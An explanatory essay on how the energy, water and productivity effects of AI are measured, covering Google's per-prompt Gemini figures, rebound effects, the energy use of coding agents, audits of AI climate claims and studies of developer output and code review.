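Alphabet reports that it bought enough renewable electricity to match 100% of its consumption, but it calculates the match over a whole year, so solar power bought for midday can offset gas power used at night. According to Trellis, a publication on corporate sustainability, Google began using certificates in 2025 that match purchases to consumption hour by hour, as a proposed change to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol would require.

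The market-based figure is the useful one for an investor who wants to know whether Google is paying for clean power. Someone who lives near a gas-fired power station that supplies a data centre will learn more from the location-based figure, and most from the figure for that grid.

### Water at the data centre and at the power station

Data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and Google used an average of 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour that reached its machines. Multiplying that rate by the energy a prompt uses, excluding overhead, gives about a quarter of a millilitre, which Google's announcement described as five drops. This counts only water that evaporates, not the fifth or so of its intake that Google returns.

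Many power stations also evaporate water, and Google did not count that. De Vries-Gao told Calma that readers of Google's estimate "only see the tip of the iceberg". The blogger Andy Masley criticised Calma's article for not giving a number for the missing water. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, he uses a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report's American average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour generated. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, that adds about 1.1 millilitres, for a total of about 1.3 millilitres, or 27 drops. Masley rounded the energy up to 0.3 Wh and got 32 drops. The average is for American data centres and Google's are spread around the world, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

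De Vries-Gao is right that most of the water was not counted, but the full amount is still tiny for one person, as Masley says. Masley puts an average American's daily water footprint, including food and energy, at 1,600 litres.

Masley, who defends Google, concedes that one of its comparisons was misleading. Elsworth and colleagues described their figure of 0.26 millilitres of water as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of up to 50 millilitres, a number taken from a paper that Ren co-wrote. Ren's estimate included the water used to generate electricity, which Google's did not. According to Masley, Ren's American average was 16.9 millilitres, and 50 was near the top of his range. When both figures count the same uses of water, the gap shrinks from about 190-fold to about 13-fold. Some of the remaining gap is probably real progress, because Ren's estimate was for GPT-3, a much older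 model.

A town whose reservoir supplies a data centre has good reason to count only the water used on site, because the power station that supplies the data centre may draw on a different river. But the town would need the figure for its own site. Google plans to use air cooling at new data centres where water is scarce, so its average across all data centres will be too high for those towns and too low for some others.

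### What Google controls

Google defends its boundary by arguing that a company should measure what it can change. It controls how busy its chips are and how many machines stand idle, and publishing a number that includes these gives its engineers a reason to improve them. Google also counted more than most earlier studies did. Their methods would have given 0.10 Wh, which Vahdat and Dean call "an optimistic scenario at best", but Google chose to publish 0.24 Wh.

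This is a good argument about energy, but it doesn't explain why Google left out the water that power stations use. Google counted the carbon from the power stations that supply it and the factories that make its equipment, even though it doesn't run the power stations or most of the factories. It also deducted the clean power it had bought from other companies' wind and solar farms. Mytton points out that the industry usually measures on-site water, which is probably the real reason for the omission.

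Ren accused Google of "hiding the critical information". That seems unfair to the paper, because Elsworth and colleagues defined their water measure at the start and gave the location-based factor a few pages later. His complaint fits the announcement better. Vahdat and Dean called their estimates "the most complete view of AI's overall footprint" there, although the estimates exclude training, and they did not mention the location-based factor or warn that power stations also use water.

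### OpenAI's average query and Mistral's 400 tokens

Two months before Google published its figure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his personal blog that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh of energy and 0.000085 gallons of water, or about a third of a millilitre (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain how he got these figures.

The figures of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT and 0.24 Wh for Gemini don't establish that ChatGPT uses 40% more energy per prompt, because Altman didn't say what his figure included. If he counted only accelerators, then at Google's proportions the full figure would be about 0.58 Wh. If he counted everything, and "average" meant the mean, ChatGPT could well be the more efficient of the two, because a few heavy prompts pull a mean above the median, which is what Google reported. Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* lists other things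 that Altman left open, such as which model he meant, whether a query was one exchange or a whole conversation, and whether reading a PDF counted.

Altman's figure is believable. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI also estimated that a typical ChatGPT prompt used about 0.3 Wh, based on assumptions about the model's size and the chips it ran on. Altman's figure is therefore useful for judging whether a query takes a fraction of a watt-hour or dozens, but not for ranking companies.

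In July 2025 the French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, done with the French environment agency and the consulting firm Carbone 4. A life-cycle assessment follows a product from manufacture through use. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token response from its assistant. Those are about 35 times Google's figure for carbon and 170 times its figure for water.

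Mistral fixed the length of the response, so its unit of service is much clearer than Google's or OpenAI's. Its study also covered training, but it described the per-response figures as marginal, meaning the extra impact of one more response, so they presumably exclude training that had already taken place. The gap with Google therefore has to come from elsewhere, and possible causes include model size, answer length, the grid, the credit for clean power and the water counted beyond the data centre. Nobody can tell from the two headline figures how much each contributes, so a buyer who used them to rank Gemini and Mistral could be badly wrong.

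### When companies publish nothing

Google, OpenAI and Mistral at least gave numbers. In a study published shortly before Google's, Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. They sorted the models by whether the developer had reported energy or emissions directly, had released enough information for others to estimate them, or had done neither. No developer reported directly before 2019. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell as companies disclosed less about their models. By early 2025, most new models again came with neither a direct report nor enough information for an estimate.

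Luccioni and colleagues also looked at the 20 most popular models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Only Llama 3.3, which accounted for 2% of the tokens, had direct environmental data. Models with enough information for an estimate accounted for 14%, and models with no information for 84%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers, so the shares among ordinary chatbot users may differ.

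Without data from companies, poor estimates can last for years. Many newspapers have reported that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this claim to a 2023 remark by Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then multiplied ten by 0.3 Wh, Google's 2009 figure for a search. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and search engines had changed greatly since 2009. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison.

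The 3 Wh estimate had a weak basis, but it may not have been absurd for its time. Google reports a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt, which implies that Gemini's median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh that people now cite as an exaggeration. When Google calls its result "substantially lower than many public estimates", it is partly comparing its 2025 models with other people's guesses about 2023 models.

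Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-wrote "Misinformation by Omission", now runs the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company. In September 2026 the group released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models, which outsiders can access only through the company that owns them. The group measured more than 20 open models on known hardware in over 2,400 test runs. It then matched each closed model with the open models that behaved most like it, and used their measured energy to estimate a range for the closed model.

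Estimated energy use for the same task varied more than 30-fold between models. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model used more energy, so price is only a rough guide. The kind of use mattered as much as the model. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy session used over 100 times as much. A company whose programmers run agents all day can learn little about its footprint from a figure for one text prompt.

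The group also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This finding and Google's 33-fold fall could both be true. CLEER compares models on the same number of tokens, regardless of how many people use each one, while Google's figure depends on which model serves the median prompt. A company could keep releasing energy-intensive flagship models while sending most of its users' prompts to smaller and smaller ones.

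Nobody outside Google can easily measure the energy use of the special chips that run Gemini, so CLEER can't check Google's claim independently and had to base its Gemini estimates on the accelerator figure Google published. Giving every model the same number of tokens also leaves out the extra energy that wordier models use.

The carbon figures in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* depend heavily on its settings. By default, it assumes that a data centre has a PUE of 1.45 and runs on its own gas generators, which emit 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, the electricity for Google's median prompt would cause about 0.2 grams of emissions, nine times Google's own figure for the same work on the same chips. Users can change both settings, and should do so when estimating the emissions of a company with cleaner power.

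According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published a comparison of its own models' energy use. Gamazaychikov told the site he hoped companies that disputed his estimates would "prove it with some actual data". Google has the data for Gemini, because it has to calculate each model's average before it can find the median.

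## Does a more efficient AI system reduce total energy use?

Google could use 33 times less energy for each Gemini prompt and still use more electricity on Gemini than it did the year before. People who call an AI system energy-efficient may have either of two objectives in mind: less energy for each task, or less energy in all. A programmer choosing between two models may want less energy per task, while a government with a climate target wants a lower total. Simple arithmetic connects them:

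total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

If energy per prompt falls 33-fold and people send 33 times as many prompts, total energy use stays the same. The total can also rise if people switch to tasks that use more energy, even if the number of tasks doesn't change.

### When the saving disappears

When something becomes cheaper, people usually use more of it, and the extra use offsets part or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a company answers 1 million questions a day at 1 watt-hour (Wh) each, which takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A new model that halves the energy per question would save 500 kWh a day if people asked the same number of questions. The actual saving depends on how many more they ask because answers are cheaper.

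| Questions a day | Energy a day | Actual saving | Share of expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 kWh | 500 kWh | 0% |
| 1.4 million | 700 kWh | 300 kWh | 40% |
| 2 million | 1,000 kWh | none | 100% |
| 3 million | 1,500 kWh | 500 kWh more used | 200% |

At 3 million questions, the more efficient model has increased total energy use. This is Jevons' paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. It occurs only if use grows by a larger factor than efficiency does. If the price of a task falls in proportion to the energy it uses, each 1% cut in price has to raise use by more than 1%. The price of an AI task may fall proportionally less than its energy use, because the price also covers chips, staff and profit. Demand then has to respond even more strongly to each price cut.

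The table assumes that cheaper answers caused all the growth. But the company might have received 3 million questions a day anyway, because it had signed a large new customer. Metered electricity use is 1,500 kWh in both cases, but in the second case the new model saves half of the 3,000 kWh that the old one would have used.

### Rising totals

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those that focus on AI used 50% more. The IEA expects the total for all data centres to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity demand.

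The companies' own figures are older and less complete. In its full report, the IEA (2026) put the combined energy use of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% in a year. The agency had to estimate Amazon's share from data on water. None of the four had published figures for 2025 when the IEA wrote the report.

If AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, and each task of a given kind took a tenth of the energy, they did roughly 15 times as much work. The big model providers reported three times as many active users, so the work per user rose about fivefold. The estimate is crude, because these data centres also train models and the tenfold figure is a round number. But it suggests that the growth came from much heavier use per person as well as from new users.

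### From chats to agents

Further gains in efficiency could well reduce the total energy used for plain chat, because people have only so many hours for reading. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, pointed out that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. The IEA also calculated that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

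That limit doesn't apply to agents, because people never see most of the text they process. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens. About 0.4% of those tokens were text the model wrote, and about 96% came from the agent rereading its earlier work at each step.

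Hausfather estimated that all this took about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, which is roughly 600 times Google's figure for a median chat prompt. He knew the exact number of tokens but had to estimate the energy per token, since Anthropic doesn't publish it. Rereading a stored token takes less energy than processing a new one, and he assumed it takes a tenth as much because its price is a tenth as high. Using three methods and a range of assumptions, he got totals between 70 and 330 kWh.

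Hausfather is also an unusually heavy user. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used a similar method and estimated that his own median session used 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's. Both estimates come to 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens, so nearly all of the difference comes from how much work each man gave his agents. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query and more than ten times as much for long reasoning and agent tasks.

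Even a small share of agent prompts can outweigh the savings on chats. If 1% of prompts went to agents and used 150 Wh each, while the rest used 0.24 Wh each, the average would be about 1.7 Wh. That is seven times the median, which would barely change. One of Hausfather's agent prompts used about 19 times as much energy as Gemini's median prompt before the 33-fold fall.

None of this makes agents inefficient. An afternoon of programming that starts with one prompt is more work than answering a question about the weather, so the two prompts aren't equal units of service. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips.

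### How much growth did efficiency cause?

Hausfather attributes the growth to Jevons' paradox. Nvidia's data-centre chips can now do about 150 times as much computation per unit of energy as in 2016, and he argues that if such gains were going to reduce AI's energy use, they would have done so by now. This is good evidence that efficiency has not been enough to lower the total, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase, because AI models also became far more capable over the same years.

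His own figures show why the cause is hard to identify. He calculates that the same eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kWh on hardware from 2020. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh, the extra electricity would have cost $78, too little to deter a Silicon Valley software company from using the tool. But the advances that save electricity also save time on expensive chips, and without those advances, an agent that uses 2.9 million tokens per prompt might have been too slow or too costly to sell. Efficiency probably helped make agents affordable, but few people would have wanted them without the separate improvements that made them good at programming.

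The IEA attributes AI's energy demand to changes in efficiency, growing uptake, and new abilities that allow more energy-intensive uses. It does not estimate how much of the new use resulted from efficiency gains. One way to find out would be to measure how usage changes when the price of an unchanged model falls. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% without changing the model, and it has records of how much customers used before and after the cut.

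The IEA describes delays in getting chips, transformers and grid connections, which limit how fast companies can build. A company with more customers than it can serve will use any capacity freed by an efficiency gain to serve those who are waiting, so its electricity use stays level even if the gain created no new demand.

### The case for looking beyond efficiency

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue from the history of AI research that efficiency gains tend to increase total use. Their example is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that showed how a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers then used more and more of the new chips, so training did not become affordable for everyone, and training a recent language model takes millions of chip-hours.

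The example has the same weakness as Hausfather's argument, since AlexNet also convinced researchers that large neural networks worked. But Varoquaux and colleagues also argue that many jobs don't need a large model, and this argument doesn't depend on what caused the growth. On tables of business data, older methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. The travel company Booking.com found that, past a certain point, more accurate models didn't bring it more value. A firm that replaces a decision-tree method with an efficient large model may use less energy than it would have with last year's large model, but still more than it needs to.

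*Efficiency Is Not Enough*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how a rebound can happen inside one laboratory. A researcher makes a model train faster on a single chip, then spends the saved time on longer training, more data and more variations, and ends up using more energy than the slower model would have. The article also argues against counting only electricity. Making the hardware accounted for 22% of the emissions from training the language model BLOOM, and more efficient chips can't remove those emissions if companies respond by buying more chips.

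But the article grants that efficiency still matters, and that it has kept the energy use of data centres from rising as fast as their computing load. Defenders of AI's growth can add that more use usually means more benefit. If a hospital's software reads three times as many scans and uses twice the electricity, the hospital may consider the extra electricity worthwhile. Someone whose objective is useful work would weigh the rise in total energy use against the benefit, and the total is decisive only when the objective is to protect the climate. Companies respond to the climate concern by arguing that AI will cut more emissions elsewhere than it causes. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector, so the savings would not have to be enormous to exceed that.

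### An audit of 154 climate claims

*The AI Climate Hoax*, published by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi in February 2026, collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions and recorded the best evidence each one cited. That evidence was a published academic paper for 26% of the claims, a corporate publication for 29%, and material from the press, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers for 8%. Another 36% cited no evidence.

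He took the statements from eight sources, which he chose for their prominence: four from Microsoft, one from Google, two chapters of a single IEA report, and a study by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. The percentages therefore describe a few influential documents rather than everything people say about AI and the climate. They also give a claim about one factory the same weight as a claim about a whole industry. In its press release, the Green Web Foundation (2026) called 74% of the claims unproven, but that is the share that cited no published academic paper. Some of those claims may rest on sound measurements that were never submitted to a journal.

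For years Google repeated that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. The IEA report said AI tools could prevent up to half of the material waste in construction, but it cited a cost-estimating company's website that gave no evidence for the number.

Google also said that a tool for mapping sunny roofs had helped its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. Joshi noticed that this figure counted the full benefit of the solar panels, including panels that people would have installed without the tool. To measure what the tool achieved, Google needed to compare emissions with what they would have been without the tool, rather than without the panels. The tool may still be good for the climate,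 because even if it had brought about only 1% of the benefit, it would have saved 60 times what it emitted.

In the audit, Joshi also classed 150 of the 154 claims as being about "traditional" AI, such as forecasting wind or reading satellite images, and only four as being about consumer generative AI, such as ChatGPT. He argues that companies use the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the energy use of generative AI, although they could build the forecasting tools without the chatbots. The criticism is largely fair, because in the projections he cites, generative AI uses six to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030.

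However, his "traditional" category includes narrow generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, and 17 claims too vague to classify more precisely. Not all of the 97% are therefore claims about older, low-energy machine learning.

The audit's supporters also have an objective. Joshi lists them in *NEW REPORT*, a post on his website, and they include Friends of the Earth U.S. and Beyond Fossil Fuels, which wants Europe's power sector to stop burning gas by 2035. Microsoft and Google have at least as much at stake on the other side. Joshi published his data, so anyone can check his coding. But he did not examine the models behind the global totals, and a count of citations cannot establish his conclusion that a net benefit is "utterly implausible".

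### The IEA's 13 exajoules

The IEA makes one of the more careful cases for large savings. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids better, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

The estimate holds only "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome", so it is a potential saving, not a forecast. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The savings may also cause a rebound in energy use. The agency expects AI to lower energy costs in heavy industry, and a steelmaker with lower costs may sell more steel.

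The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. If this range and the 3% saving are percentages of the same total, growth would add 4 to 17 EJ. The net effect could then be anywhere from a 9 EJ fall in demand to a 4 EJ rise, before counting the data centres' own electricity. The saving and the high growth estimate both assume wide uptake, so combining the full saving with the smallest growth effect would be optimistic. Higher growth would also make people richer, which matters to a finance ministry even if it doesn't help the climate.

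The agency concludes that energy policy and energy technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will. Hausfather reaches a similar view about his own emissions. Running his agent sessions on largely clean power would cut those emissions by about 90% without changing the model or how often he uses it.

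## Does faster work with AI mean more valuable output?

A company that sells AI coding tools could truthfully say that they raise programmers' output 17-fold if it counts lines of code, 2.8-fold if it counts saved changes, or 30% if it counts finished versions of a program. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated all three effects from the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The paper covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as a person types. Interactive agents edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is added to the program.

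| Unit of output | Level with all the tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software. The figure for each of the other levels is the sum of separate estimates for the three generations of tools. Those estimates are based partly on different developers, so there may be no individual developer who wrote 17 times as much code.

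Programmers often take up a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seem to work without AI may now use it privately. They checked this method on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting gain, while people who adopted Docker, which packages programs to run on different machines, made 23% more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, so most of that gain would remain even if busy spells explained the whole Docker effect.

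The evidence on releases is weaker, because the calculation had to exclude most developers, who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, but by about 1% or less among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. Different people adopted each tool, so the gap doesn't prove that Claude Code is better. All of them adopted their tools by the end of 2025. The gain in commits among Claude Code's early users jumped when a stronger model came out in November 2025, so the effects of current tools are probably larger.

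None of the units in the table represents a fixed amount of useful software. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines. A release may contain one small repair or a year's work, so a developer who puts more into each release could double the value of her software with only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, and the true gain in useful software could well be above 30%, though it is very unlikely to be anywhere near 17-fold.

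Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, replied that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

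### Why so little of the extra code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production in stages. At each stage, a person or a tool combines the output of the stage below with new effort. Someone has to assemble lines into a working file, review the pull request, and test the program before its release. If a tool speeds up only the writing, the gain at each later stage is

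gain = [θ × (gain at the stage below)^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a gain of 2 means twice as much output. θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to the supply from the stage below. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a larger supply makes up for a shortage of effort at that stage. If σ is well above 1, plentiful code can largely replace scarce reviewing time. If it is zero, a stage needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs frames and wheels, and extra frames produce no extra bicycles.

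The values that best fit the data on autocomplete are about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ. An elasticity of 0.25 is close to the bicycle case, so most of the extra code waits for the people who have to deal with it. With these values, autocomplete's 3.3-fold rise in lines of code should lead to a 1.54-fold rise in files, 1.30-fold in commits and 1.09-fold in releases. The measured gains were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. The model also implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

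Interactive agents have already exceeded that ceiling, raising releases by 20%. This is consistent with the model, because agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. But it shows that the bottleneck can move, and a tool that reliably tested and reviewed code could raise releases much more than any tool so far. The value of 0.25 is also rough. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit five observations about autocomplete, assumed both were the same at every stage, and describe the exercise as suggestive.

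### More apps, but no more use

Released software may not benefit anyone, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed.

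Total use did not rise with the number of apps. In all three stores, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the evidence rules out the main ways in which the extra apps could have benefited consumers. That seems too strong. Ratings are a poor measure of how much an app helps the people who use it, and three months is a short time for users to find a new one. An app that a shopkeeper writes to track her own stock may save her hours a week without attracting a single rating. The figures also leave out software that companies write for internal use. But the figures do show that a growing number of apps is poor evidence of a growing benefit to the public. The new apps may be worse, or people may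 have no more time for apps than before, and the study doesn't establish which.

### Three times as fast, but at what?

Counting finished products doesn't fully solve the problem, because AI also changes which products people choose to make. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. Before AI, a document takes her one hour and a pull request five, so she completes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. With AI, a pull request also takes one hour, so she completes four of each.

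With AI, the work she used to do in an 8-hour day takes 4.8 hours, so she is 1.67 times as fast at it. The work she now does in a day would have taken 24 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast at that. METR assumes that the value of her work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which is higher, for a given total, when the two are balanced. By this formula, the value of her day's work rises from 1.79 to 4, or 2.24 times as much.

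If someone asks the engineer how much AI speeds her up, she will probably think of what she did today and answer "three times". Her answer is honest but exaggerates her gain, because without AI she would never have spent 20 hours on four pull requests. METR calls a job a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and such a job adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. By the same reckoning, the academic worked 3.9 times as fast that week, even if hardly anyone visits the site.

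METR reasons that the gain in value lies between the two gains in speed, but only if people divide their time to produce the most value and correctly judge how much AI helps with each task. An engineer who builds more dashboards than her employer needs because she enjoys it could work much faster with AI while producing very little extra value.

The problem also affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity by about 17%. They found that people used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for a task by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high. Someone who uses Claude to translate a paragraph in a fifth of the time may not save as much time on all her other translation work, and she may request some translations only because they are now so quick.

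METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 about how AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. The median estimates of value with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without it.

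The difference between speed and value is more believable than the figures themselves. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200 each. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but didn't. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

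The survey also left the objective unspecified, because it defined value as whatever respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. A doctoral student may value an elegant tool that her supervisor considers a distraction, so both could report the gain accurately and still give very different numbers.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Companies and governments often rely on people's own estimates of their productivity, as Microsoft did in advertising its Copilot assistant and several civil services did in trials of AI. METR compared such estimates with measured times in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Yet the programmers believed AI had made them faster,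 and their estimates of its effect on their time were too favorable by 40 percentage points on average.

The slowdown was measured in 16 people using the tools of early 2025, so it isn't evidence about the far more capable agents that programmers use today. The gap between the believed and measured effects of AI on speed may still matter, but its present size is unknown, so subtracting 40 points from every new survey would be a mistake. In the 2026 survey, METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They know about the earlier result, so they may have corrected for a common error or overcorrected.

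METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones (METR, 2026). The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so both include the possibility of no effect.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the trial lost the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More programmers refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Others worked on something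 else while an AI agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable.

Some posts soon simplified the result, saying that METR had now found an 18% boost in productivity. Bowley (2026) objected to these posts in *METR's developer productivity research*. METR had said that its data gave an unreliable signal of the current effect. AI was probably speeding up these programmers by late 2025, but the trial couldn't determine by how much. METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, or choosing the tasks itself. Higher pay might bring back the enthusiasts. If METR chose the tasks, programmers couldn't withhold the ones that suit AI, but the tasks might be less like their real work.

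### A company that doubled its pull requests

Trials of single tasks also don't show what happens when a whole company speeds up. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

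The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues can't say how much of this doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and much of the rise happened across all developers at the same time. Their main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised that developer's output by 46%. The gain was only about 12% at first and grew with use. The company had unusually good conditions, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

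The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference mainly with automated reviews.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

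A manager who wants more software has good reasons to call this a success. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share that received some human review fell from 89% to 68%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. The money looks well spent too. Claude Code cost the company $856 per developer in April 2026. If AI raised output by 46%, each extra pull request cost about $61, which is probably less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

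Someone responsible for keeping the software running could read the same figures as a burden that the engineers writing code had passed to others. The number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold. As review loads grew, the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and they may need that knowledge during an outage two years later. Under the target, engineers got credit for merged pull requests but not for careful reading, so they were rewarded for adding to their colleagues' load.

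The disagreement depends largely on faults that nobody has counted. Counts of undone changes include only the mistakes that someone notices and reverses, and the study had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. If many of the faults were new, the target counted both the mistake and its repair as output. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against this. To settle the question, the company would have to record the hours people spend on review and trace later failures to the changes that caused them.

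### Work that lands on colleagues

Office workers can pass work on to a colleague in the same way when they send a long document that AI wrote in a minute. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the recipient, who had to check claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the job. Labelling the document as AI-generated didn't necessarily help. One respondent complained about colleagues who added a note asking the reader to verify the content: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

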